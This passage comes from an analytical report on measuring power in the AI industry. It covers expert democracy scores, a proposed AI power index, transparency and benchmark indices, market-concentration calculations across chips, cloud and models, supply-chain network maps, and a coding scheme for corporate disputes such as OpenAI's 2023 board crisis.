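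Expert scores can detect changes in practice even when the formal rules stay the same. KEYT, a US broadcaster, reports that V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy after the first year of Donald Trump's second term. V-Dem's researchers cite, among other changes, a steep drop in legislative constraints, which they attribute to a Republican-controlled Congress. Congress still has its constitutional powers, so a Banzhaf calculation based only on the rules would have missed the change. Democracy Without Borders cites the new report's estimate that 74 per cent of people worldwide live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies.

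These scores describe what governments do. If most voters began getting their political news from one company's chatbot, without any pressure from the state, experts would still answer V-Dem's questions about government filtering and censorship the same way. V-Dem is therefore useful here mainly for its method and for its evidence on whether governments still face the checks that might also let them restrain a company.

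### Whether the experts' standards drift

The V-Dem model gives each expert a set of cut-offs for each question that stays the same over time. This corrects for one expert being stricter than another, but not for experts becoming stricter in the same year. If news about the decline of democracy made experts everywhere gloomier, they might give lower marks to countries that hadn't changed, and the averages would show a worldwide decline.

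The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng made this objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They looked at facts that need little judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They thought the simplest explanation for the mismatch was that the experts' standards had changed, but accepted that they couldn't rule out that leaders had switched to subtler methods which only an informed observer would notice. Members of the V-Dem team disputed their conclusions, and Coppedge and colleagues direct readers to a detailed 2024 analysis by Tetteh and Edgell of how plausible drift in experts' standards is.

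Countable facts can't show on their own whether experts' standards have drifted, because a leader who wins elections by intimidating newspaper owners can get much the same results as a popular one. Vignettes, which are descriptions of invented countries for experts to rate, test this more directly. If experts rate the same invented country lower each year, their standards have changed. This test could still miss a mood that affects only how experts judge real governments. A mood that affects all experts equally would distort the trend over time but leave comparisons between countries in the same year largely intact.

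Scores for AI companies would be at least as vulnerable as country scores to shifts in experts' standards. Opinions of these companies can change within weeks after a scandal or an impressive product, and such a change could be mistaken for the trend that repeated scoring is meant to find. Researchers would need to include the same vignettes in every round, starting with the first, because they can't reconstruct the experts' earlier standards afterwards.

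### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues cite V-Dem as a model for the AI Power Disparity Index, their proposed measure of how AI changes the distribution of power. They start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For the power of each group (A) over each other group (B), they propose a vector of six entries, which are kept separate rather than merged into one number. Four entries come from Dahl: the bases, means, scope and degree of A's power over B. The other two are the cost to A and the cost to B.

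For example, the bases of the technology sector's power over academia include money, data and computing power. The means include hiring researchers away from universities, funding projects and granting access to advanced models. The scope might include which subjects academics study, and the degree would be how much more likely they are to study a subject because of a company's offer.

Each of the four groups has some power over the other three, which gives 12 relationships and 72 entries, six for each relationship. The groups are crude. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "technology sector" covers both the largest corporations and small start-ups, and suggest that a final version could divide it into ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries, many of which would need several indicators.

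One of the entries, the cost to B, also needs a clearer definition. In the main text it is Baldwin's cost of complying with A's demands, but in the diagram of the vector it is Harsanyi's cost of refusing them. A university might lose little by accepting a company's standard contract but a great deal by refusing it, if refusal meant losing the computers its laboratories depend on. Two scorers using different definitions would enter opposite values for the same relationship.

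Kim and colleagues do not want every relationship to be equal. For example, they think governments should arguably have more power than companies over passing regulations. The index is meant to show change, and people would then have to argue about which changes are bad.

For building it, they adopt a procedure from a 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A composite indicator is another name for an index. The handbook recommends ten steps:

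1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Estimate missing values.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale.
6. Choose weights and combine the indicators.
7. Test how far the result depends on uncertain data and on the choices in the earlier steps.
8. Return to the data to see which indicators drive the result.
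9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results visually.

The paper completes only the first step. It publishes no scores for any company or group, and no edition with scores appears to have come out since its conference publication in October 2025. Nobody can yet cite the index as evidence that AI developers have gained or lost power.

For the remaining choices, Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which a group of experts works through a difficult question without a meeting that the most confident speaker can dominate. Participants answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and answer again. In their version, participants first judge whether the whole idea is sound. In later rounds they consider the actors, the indicators, the data sources, how to handle missing data and who should publish the results. The organisers repeat the process until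 the answers stop changing, then ask participants to comment on a final design.

Anonymity matters more than usual here because the participants have power over one another. An academic whose laboratory relies on a company's grant might hesitate to contradict that company's representative in a meeting. Recruitment is a harder problem. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with the organisers' contacts and asking them for more names, but recognise that this tends to produce a like-minded panel. They would correct this by recruiting from the groups that were missing.

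The Delphi method can produce stable answers that are wrong. Experts who share a mistaken belief will agree on it quickly, and more rounds won't reveal what a company has kept secret. The method seems better suited to designing the index than to scoring it. For scoring, V-Dem's approach has an advantage because its experts never see one another's answers and the published uncertainty shows their disagreement.

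### How weights decide the ranking

As with averages of Dahl's M, the weights chosen in the handbook's sixth step can reverse a ranking of companies. Suppose developer X scores 0.9 on computing power and 0.3 on reach (the share of the population that uses its products), while developer Y scores 0.5 on computing power and 0.8 on reach. The table applies five rules to these scores.

| Rule | X | Y |
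|---|---|---|
| Computing power 0.7, reach 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Computing power 0.3, reach 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Multiply the two scores | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Average of the first rule and the product | 0.495 | 0.495 |

With additive weights, X leads only if computing power counts for more than five-ninths (about 56 per cent) of the total. X would therefore rank as the more powerful company at a weight of 60 per cent, and Y would at 50 per cent. Few experts could defend choosing one of those weights over the other.

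Adding the scores lets strength in one area compensate for weakness in another, while multiplying them treats every area as necessary, so a company with enormous computing power but no users would score zero. A zero score might be reasonable for power over public opinion but quite wrong for power over smaller companies that rent the company's chips.

V-Dem faced this choice with its Electoral Democracy Index, which has five components, including clean elections and the share of people who can vote. The team found good arguments for both rules and gave each half the weight. The last row of the table also weights the two rules equally, and X, which leads clearly under the first rule, is then tied.

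For democracies, the choice of formula matters little. Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from the official formula correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from several alternatives, because countries that do well on one component usually do well on the others. This may not hold for AI developers, since a company can have huge data centres and few direct users, or a popular chatbot that runs on rented computers. The ranking depends more on the weights when the components are less closely correlated.

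Normalisation can mislead in a similar way. If an index scores computing power as a fraction of the leader's, a developer with 90 units scores 0.9 when the leader has 100. If the developer grows to 120 units while the leader grows to 200, its score drops to 0.6, even though it can do more than before. Such a score is suitable for measuring a company's relative position, but not what it can do by itself. To avoid misleading readers, an index should publish the separate scores and the range of weights over which each company stays ahead.

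### A working measure of withheld information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies in three editions on how much they tell the public. These companies develop foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models used to build many different products. The index is narrower than an index of power, but it is relevant to one form of information control, withholding information.

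*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100, using 100 indicators. These cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One group of indicators, for instance, covers whether the company names its top five sources of each kind of data, such as licensed data or data from users. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

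IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 40.69. Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers that let others download their models tended to disclose more, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do so, scored only 32 and 26.

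Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. The last two gaps make it especially hard to measure power. For example, a researcher who wants to know how many hiring decisions a model influences has to rely on the developer for much of the answer.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The team changed both the indicators and the companies it scored in 2025, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that developers suddenly became far more secretive. The four companies that joined that year averaged only 21.5. The other nine averaged about 49, so the new companies account for roughly half of the fall. The team also raised the standard for several indicators, so the same disclosure could earn a point in 2024 and none in 2025.

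The rise in 2024 calls for similar caution. The team first asked companies to submit reports that year, and the companies used them to publish new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average. Some of the improvement therefore reflects the companies' willingness to submit reports.

Individual facts are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change in scoring standards can't explain that. Stanford CRFM also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The two lists of companies differed, but Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024 and left the team to compile the first draft in 2025. This evidence supports a modest decline in openness at several large developers, but not a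 17-point collapse across the industry.

A company can also score low without withholding anything it knows. If it publishes nothing about its model's effect on employment because it has never studied the question, it loses the same point as a company that did the study and hid the results.

The main objection to using the index as a measure of power is that a developer can disclose what it does without being accountable for it. Suppose a developer announces that it will train its models on customers' documents, that customers can't opt out and that it will hear no appeals. It has been transparent about the policy but has given up no control. To hold it to account, somebody would need the power to demand a justification and to impose a penalty or reverse the decision. Kim and colleagues regard a description of what powerful actors are doing as a precondition for accountability, which seems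 right, but that description can be available for years without anyone being held to account.

Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. An index would therefore be more useful if its scorers also asked what outsiders could do with each disclosure. For a safety test, they might ask whether an independent laboratory had repeated it and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

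### Control over benchmarks

Most public claims about AI capabilities come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A company that influences which benchmarks people use, or how they interpret the scores, has some control over what others can learn about AI. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this as epistemic power over the story of AI progress.

Their formal model shows how a score can stop being informative without anyone miscalculating it:

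s = q + ξ + ε / B

The public sees the score s but wants to know the model's real quality, q. ξ is systematic bias, for example from test questions that were in the training data, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which here means its ability to distinguish between the best models. The noise is divided by B, so its variance is divided by B squared, and halving B quadruples the variance.

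B falls as models improve. If every leading model gets the same 90 questions right on a 100-question test, the ranking depends on the other ten. A developer that has trained its model on five of those ten could move from last place to first without the model becoming any better at the underlying task. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing the hard questions becomes steeply more expensive as models advance, because fewer people can write them. Their evidence for this shortage comes from micro1, a platform for expert work, and covers just over a thousand professionals, so it may not represent the wider market.

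The people who pay for the hardest questions or hold the answers thus become more important over time. For each benchmark in a company's product announcement, researchers could record who wrote it, who funded it, who had access to the questions beforehand and who ran the test. They could then track the share of headline results that a developer produced on tests it owned or paid for. A rising share would suggest growing control over information, but it wouldn't show that the results were false or that regulators and customers had acted on them.

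This indicator would also expose a weakness in simple transparency scores. An index that awarded a point for every disclosure would reward publishing a benchmark's questions, but Esposito and Zhang point out that this makes the benchmark less valid because developers can train on them. They add that publishing the procedure makes a benchmark more trustworthy, and they recommend secret questions, open procedures and independent management. Outsiders need developers to disclose how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests, and Wan and colleagues found that no company reports this adequately.

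### Models that stay inside the company

A developer knows more about its unreleased models than anyone else does. Suppose its best public model can complete 50 of 100 difficult office tasks, while a model it uses internally can complete 80. Legislators will draft rules and customers will sign long contracts based on the public model's performance, while the developer negotiates with both groups knowing that its internal model is more capable. This is private knowledge, just as an undisclosed safety test is. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is poorly suited to detecting it because the index concentrates on flagship models.

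One obvious indicator is the capability gap, the difference between the internal and public models' scores on the same tasks, which is 30 points in this example. The other is the delay between when a company starts using a model internally and when the public can use it.

Neither the delay before release nor the capability gap is easy to interpret. A company may hold a model back because it is still testing the model's safety, the model costs too much to run, or it wants to use the model before competitors have anything similar. Regulators might reasonably welcome a long delay for safety testing but worry about one that gives the company a head start. The gap also matters less if outsiders know about it. A developer that gave a regulator and independent evaluators early access would have the same capability gap as one that told nobody, but much less private knowledge. Researchers should therefore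 record who knew about each model, and when, as well as the size of the gap.

The delay before release is also easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer has built five models. It released three of them after two, four and six months, and has held the other two for 12 and 18 months so far. The average delay for all five is at least 8.4 months, but a researcher working from release announcements would see only the first three and report an average of four. The error is largest for the companies that hold back the most. To avoid it, developers would have to register each model with an outside body when they start using it, whether or not they ever release it.

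## Market shares, computing power and business ties

An expert's score can reflect a company's reputation as much as its real position. Researchers can also use records of chips, sales and contracts, although companies keep many of the most useful ones private. *The AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Market shares are meaningful only within a single layer, because a company can dominate one layer and rent everything it needs from another.

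### Chips and the companies that own them

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60 per cent, with Google's and Amazon's own chips making up most of the rest. A 60 per cent share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

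Other estimates of Nvidia's share are higher. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives 90 per cent for 2023, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate of 98 per cent. Those figures cover only graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes, so they exclude Google's chips, which are of another type. Much of the apparent fall of a third in Nvidia's share between the 2023 and 2026 figures could therefore come from the change in which chips were counted.

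Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

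These estimates don't fit Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. If those three companies did, Meta and Oracle would have less than 5 per cent between them, but Epoch AI lists Meta among the four largest owners.

The shares put rough limits on the HHI. Google's 25 per cent contributes 625 points. The other four companies share about 46 per cent, which adds at least 529 points, so the HHI can't be much below 1,150. A high estimate is about 1,560, which assumes that one of the four matches Google, the others have 11, 5 and 5 per cent, and nobody outside the five has more than 5 per cent. US agencies would call a market with either HHI moderately concentrated.

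Epoch AI's figures are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. It estimates that Google's own chips are equivalent to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million Nvidia H100s, a gap of about 7 per cent of the world total. It converts chips into H100s by comparing how many basic operations each can perform per second, which ignores differences in memory and software. The eight-point rise since early 2024 is therefore decent evidence of growing concentration, but its exact size is uncertain.

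Chip ownership also doesn't measure how much computing power a developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI is listed with almost none. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half. Much of the rest runs systems such as advertising and social media feeds, or serves other cloud customers.

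A cloud provider can raise its prices or decline to renew a contract, while the developer renting its chips decides what to train and how the resulting model behaves. How much power the provider has over the developer depends on whether the developer can rent elsewhere. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which Korinek and Vipra thought gave it significant leverage. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, so Microsoft could have lost some of its power over OpenAI even if it had doubled its stock of chips in the meantime.

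An HHI for sellers doesn't measure the bargaining power of buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates, Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Those customers can't easily replace Nvidia, but losing one would hurt Nvidia badly, and Google and Amazon already design their own chips.

### Cloud services, models and revenue

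The OECD reports that the three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023. Even if the three were equal in size, this would give an HHI of about 1,825, just above the threshold for high concentration. But the figure is old and covers all cloud services, including ordinary storage and websites.

Current revenue shares for AI models are much harder to find. The OECD says market-share data are difficult to obtain, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held when BIS economists listed the largest AI companies in early 2026. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft had 30 per cent and Google had 7 per cent. These three shares contribute 2,470 points to the HHI. But Microsoft was selling services built on OpenAI's models, so counting by model instead of by seller raises OpenAI's share to 69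 per cent and the total to 4,810.

The count by seller suits a study of who could overcharge customers, because Microsoft set the prices and contract terms for its own customers. The count by model is better for studying influence over information, because OpenAI had trained the model that answered those customers' questions.

| Layer | Known shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by designer, latest estimate | Nvidia over 60% | Over 3,600 |
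| AI computing power, by owner, end of 2025 | Google about 25%, four others about 46% | About 1,150 to 1,560 |
| Cloud services, 2023 | Top three 74% | At least 1,825 |
| Generative AI spending, by seller, end of 2023 | 39%, 30% and 7% | At least 2,470 |
| Generative AI spending, by model, end of 2023 | 69% and 7% | At least 4,810 |

Better revenue data exist for whole companies. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, studied the world's 20 largest AI firms. At the end of 2024, the listed firms among them accounted for 11 per cent of revenue and 21 per cent of capital investment among all listed companies in the United States, excluding banks, other financial firms and property trusts. In South Korea, the shares were 12 and 26 per cent. These figures include phones, advertising and everything else the firms sell, so they measure the resources available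 for AI rather than income from it.

The same study shows that the large American firms each operated in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s. They now operate in three or four, and some are in all five. An HHI for a single layer does not measure this spread. If four equal companies run each layer, every layer has an HHI of 2,500 whether the industry contains 20 separate companies or the same four throughout. In the second case, a start-up in a dispute with its cloud provider may find that the same company is also its chip supplier, its main competitor and the owner of the app store.

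Companies can also gain influence over competitors without buying them. Frost and colleagues found that the large American firms recently took part in nearly 70 per cent of investment deals involving companies that make AI models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Inflection continued to exist, so the deal would not have changed a count of developers.

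### A changing lead within a small group

The OECD has studied competition between models without using market shares, by finding the best model a customer could buy at each price. It calls the line through these models the AI economic frontier. Over the past three years, the number of developers on the line has risen from 2 to 8, and developers typically stay on it for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent.

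None of this rules out a small, stable group at the top. If eight developers take turns having the best model for three months each, the same eight are still at the top after two years, and a company that can't afford the chips never joins them.

There is some evidence of such a group. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the makers of the four top-rated models, with Meta in the top ten. Epoch AI named the same five as the best-resourced developers at the end of 2025. The group isn't closed, though. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The growth from 2 developers to 8 also counts against a fixed group.

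When the lead changes hands quickly, any one developer is limited in what it can demand. A hospital that dislikes a price rise can threaten to move to a model that is nearly as good, provided that it hasn't built its record-keeping around the current one. This threat doesn't work against a condition that every developer imposes. If all eight developers keep patients' questions for 30 days, the hospital has to accept this or do without a model, even if the developers never agreed on the policy. The developers may also want the same thing from legislators, and a new leader every three months would not weaken their common position.

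The count of eight may also overstate how much choice a particular customer has, because a cheap, modest model and an expensive, excellent one can both be on the frontier. A translation service may be able to use any of the eight, while a laboratory that needs the best available model at any price may have only one or two options. Researchers should therefore record how long each lead lasts, how many of the leading developers were already there a year earlier, and how many could meet the needs of a given type of customer.

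### Economies of scale and interchangeable models

Korinek and Vipra think that today's competition could end in much greater concentration, partly because of developers' costs. Training a foundation model is very expensive, adapting it to a particular use costs less, and running it for one more customer is cheap. If training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year, a developer with 10 million customers must charge each one $120 to cover its costs in the first year. A developer with 100 million customers needs to charge only $30. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

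Training costs have also been rising quickly, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $10 billion to stay competitive, the market can support six developers. If the market then triples while the cost of competing rises sixfold, it can support three. The argument depends heavily on whether costs or expected profits will grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra say is unclear.

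AI markets have a feedback loop that earlier digital markets lacked. Developers use their own models to write software and do research, so the company with the best internal model may build the next one faster. Its lead could then grow until nobody else could catch up. This might begin with a model that the public has never seen, and market shares would then shift only after the lead had become hard to reverse.

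Fierce competition today doesn't guarantee that the market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms fought for years, at a loss, before one or a few of them took over. But people join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Data from users can improve a foundation model, but it isn't the main source of better quality. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that smaller firms can catch up if extra data soon stops helping much.

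The case on the other side is that models are becoming interchangeable. In November 2024, the two top-rated models were 37 points apart on a leaderboard that uses the rating formula from chess. The probability that users prefer the higher-rated model is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Δ is the difference in ratings. A gap of 37 points gives a probability of 55.3 per cent, so users would have preferred the second-best model almost half the time. When products are this similar, customers choose on price. Korinek and Vipra noted that developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

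*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates two questions that this debate often combines, namely how interchangeable models become and how much one costs to build. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, many companies can supply them, as with generic medicines. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, a few giant companies supply them at similar prices, as with crude oil. If models remain distinct, high building costs would favour the largest technology companies, and low costs would favour specialists. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios.

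The fall in prices since 2024 supports the view that models are becoming interchangeable, but not that they are becoming cheap to build. The OECD also warns that AI agents use far more computation per task than simple chatbots, so customers' total bills may rise even as the unit price falls. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a Decentralization Research Center study based partly on 36 interviews, found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models. Customers would still need to know whether those alternatives are good enough and what switching would cost.

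### How researchers mapped the business ties

Market shares don't show who depends on whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, by Sarah Cen and colleagues, maps supply, funding and ownership links among about 9,700 organisations, using over 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. *The geography of AI firms*, by the BIS researchers Rishabh and Shreeti, identifies 1,246 companies that produce AI, assigns each to a layer and shows where they operate.

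Cen and colleagues build the map in four steps:

1. They start with 36 model developers and run automated Google searches for each one, month by month, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing".
2. They download the text of every page that isn't behind a paywall or a block on automated access.
3. A language model reads each page twice and lists every relationship it finds between two named organisations, with a short description and the supporting evidence.
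4. The model labels each relationship by type, such as supply, investment or ownership, and by direction. If Amazon invests in Anthropic, the arrow runs from Amazon to Anthropic.

The process produced about 100,000 ties, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged different names for the same company, dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, and counted repeated reports of the same type of tie in the same month only once. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

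A manual check of 50 relationships found 45 correct in every detail examined. The sources for four others could no longer be checked, and in the remaining case the model had labelled a completed deal as proposed. This is a good result for the ties on the map, but the check couldn't find ties that the map had missed.

### Why the rankings differ

The paper ranks organisations by several measures. Degree is the number of ties an organisation has. Betweenness is the share of shortest routes between other organisations that pass through it. PageRank measures how often someone would visit each organisation if they followed arrows through the network at random and occasionally jumped to a random organisation. SpringRank treats each arrow as a spring that is at rest when the supplier is one level above its customer, then finds the levels at which the springs are least stretched.

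These measures can give very different results for the same network. In one small example, a chip factory supplies one chip designer, the designer supplies one cloud company, and the cloud company supplies three AI developers.

| Organisation | Degree | Shortest routes through it | PageRank (factory = 1) | SpringRank order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1st |
| Designer | 2 | 4 | 1.85 | 2nd |
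| Cloud company | 4 | 6 | 2.57 | 3rd |
| Each developer | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 4th |

Everybody else would eventually run out of chips if the factory closed, but only SpringRank ranks it first. No routes pass through the factory and it has the lowest PageRank, because no arrows lead to it.

The real map shows a similar pattern. Google comes first by degree, with 1,345 ties, and by betweenness. OpenAI has the highest PageRank, probably because so many well-connected organisations send it money, chips and services. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream (1,817), but when Cen and colleagues count only supply ties, it drops to eighth by PageRank among the 15 best-connected organisations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, comes first by SpringRank but isn't among the top 15 by degree.

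SpringRank is a better guide to dependence than the other three, but it has a serious weakness. It measures how far upstream a company is, but not how hard that company would be to replace. Groq, a small chip company, and Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which sell computing power, rank just below TSMC. A developer could probably replace any one of these four, but would have great difficulty replacing TSMC's factories. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how many alternatives each customer has and how long a switch would take.

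The United States, its federal agencies and its military are near the bottom of the SpringRank list. They buy AI products but supply few, and the ranking leaves out regulation. The US government can ban a chip export that both TSMC and Nvidia want to make, so it can have power over companies above it in the supply chain despite its low position.

### Whether concentration is rising

Cen and colleagues also calculate how unequally ties are spread among companies. They report the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, so the table also gives the equivalent on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000.

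| Ties included | Companies | Gini | Top tenth's share | HHI (0–1) | HHI (0–10,000) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 200 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 120 | 83.1 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 250 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 540 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 260 | 38.2 |
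| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 360 | 27.6 |

Ties around computing and hardware are the most concentrated by every measure, which agrees with the chip data. Otherwise the columns give very different impressions of concentration. The Gini coefficient of 0.835 and the top tenth's 80 per cent share of all ties suggest extreme inequality. But the top tenth of 3,677 companies is still about 368 companies, and the HHI is only 200.

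The paper bases its claim that concentration is rising on a chart of the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI, all of which it describes as trending roughly upward. The first two fell during 2023, and a later rise in them points to greater inequality. But a rise in 1/HHI means that concentration is falling, because 1/HHI is the effective number of companies.

All three can rise together. For example, if ten companies have 100 ties each and ninety small companies then enter with one tie each, nothing changes for the original ten.

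| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 100 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.82 |
| Top tenth's share | 10% | 92% |
| 1/HHI | 10 | 11.9 |

The Gini coefficient rises sharply because there are now ninety very small companies to compare with the large ones. The top tenth's share rises sharply because that tenth used to be one company and is now ten. The leading companies have gained no ties, and together they hold slightly less of the total than before.

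Cen and colleagues advise readers to compare 1/HHI with the number of companies. On that basis the example does look more concentrated, since 1/HHI falls from 100 per cent of the number of companies to 12 per cent. The ratio is a reasonable measure of inequality, but someone who needs a supplier cares more about the number of serious candidates, which hasn't fallen.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that concentration is rising. If the chart's third line is 1/HHI, as labelled, the evidence is mixed and doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the largest companies' activity is growing faster than everyone else's. If the line is actually the HHI, mislabelled, all three measures indicate rising concentration. Tracking the combined share of the same ten companies from 2022 to 2026 would test this, because small newcomers could not raise that figure.

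### Why ties in the news are not market strength

The map gives no extra weight to large deals. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts as one investment tie in the month of the report, as would a $1 million investment in a start-up. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

However, the map gives more weight to well-publicised ties, because it counts a tie once for each month in which it is reported. Microsoft and OpenAI appear as investment partners in all 48 months, so their relationship counts 48 times under investment alone. A ten-year contract for an essential component might appear only once, when the companies signed it, or never if they kept it secret. About 80 per cent of the monthly ties each come from a single document, so missing one article can remove a tie.

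The search method also influences who looks important. Each of the 36 starting developers gets up to 60 search results a month, whether it is OpenAI or a small company such as Numenta. This equal limit tends to shrink the differences among the 36, while everyone else appears only if an article about one of the 36 mentions them. ASML, the Dutch company that sells chip manufacturers the machines for printing the most advanced chips, appears in the paper's examples mainly as an investor in the French developer Mistral. The searches are also in English and run from San Francisco, so they probably miss many Chinese and European ties.

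The effective number for models is 27.6, which the researchers see as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36. That seems too generous, because searching for 36 names will produce many ties to those names however power is distributed, and a different starting list would give a different number. Their list also includes Inflection and Adept, which lost important staff to Microsoft and Amazon in 2024 through deals that Korinek and Vipra describe as acquisitions by proxy.

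The HHI has a further problem when it is calculated from counts of ties. Every tie has two parties, so if each party gets credit for it, no company can hold more than half of the total. If Nvidia were the only seller and had 100 customers with no other ties, it would have a 50 per cent share and each customer would have 0.5 per cent. The HHI would be about 0.25, which gives an effective number of about four even though the market has only one seller.

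Even a correctly weighted tie would not show which side had more bargaining power. The map has 26 documents on OpenAI and Reddit, the discussion site that licenses its users' posts for AI products. In May 2024, reports described a partnership that would help both. By July 2026, Google's AI summaries were reducing visits to websites, and Reddit was reconsidering what it gained from such deals. Its agreement with OpenAI, which one report valued at around $70 million, expires in 2027. OpenAI may turn out to depend on the posts, or Reddit on the money, but the count of ties is the same in both cases. The terms of the next contract will be better evidence of each company's bargaining power.

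## Disputes that show who can overrule whom

An open dispute, unlike a count of business ties, can sometimes show which company would give way to another. Dahl's decision method records who prevails when actors want different things. Researchers can apply it to disputes inside AI companies and to disputes between those companies and governments, customers or each other.

Researchers can compare these disputes only if they ask the same questions about each one, so the coding sheet below has six fields to fill in for every case. Researchers should fill in the preferences and vetoes from evidence that predates the outcome, because once they know who won, it is easy to conclude that the winner had always been the stronger side.

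| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Issue | One question, narrow enough to have a clear answer |
| Actors | Everyone who tried to affect the answer, including people with no formal role |
| Preferences | What each actor wanted beforehand, with a date and a source |
| Vetoes | Who could block each possible answer, by right or in practice |
| Outcome | What happened, and when the researcher last checked |
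| Cost of resisting | What each side would lose by holding out |

### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had the right to decide, but employees and investors had more control over the result despite having no vote, so a measure based only on the directors' voting power would have missed their influence.

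It is better to code this dispute as "Should Altman remain chief executive?" than as safety against profit. The evidence is enough to answer that question, and an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had prompted his dismissal. The answer doesn't show whether the same employees would have supported him if he had wanted to release a dangerous model.

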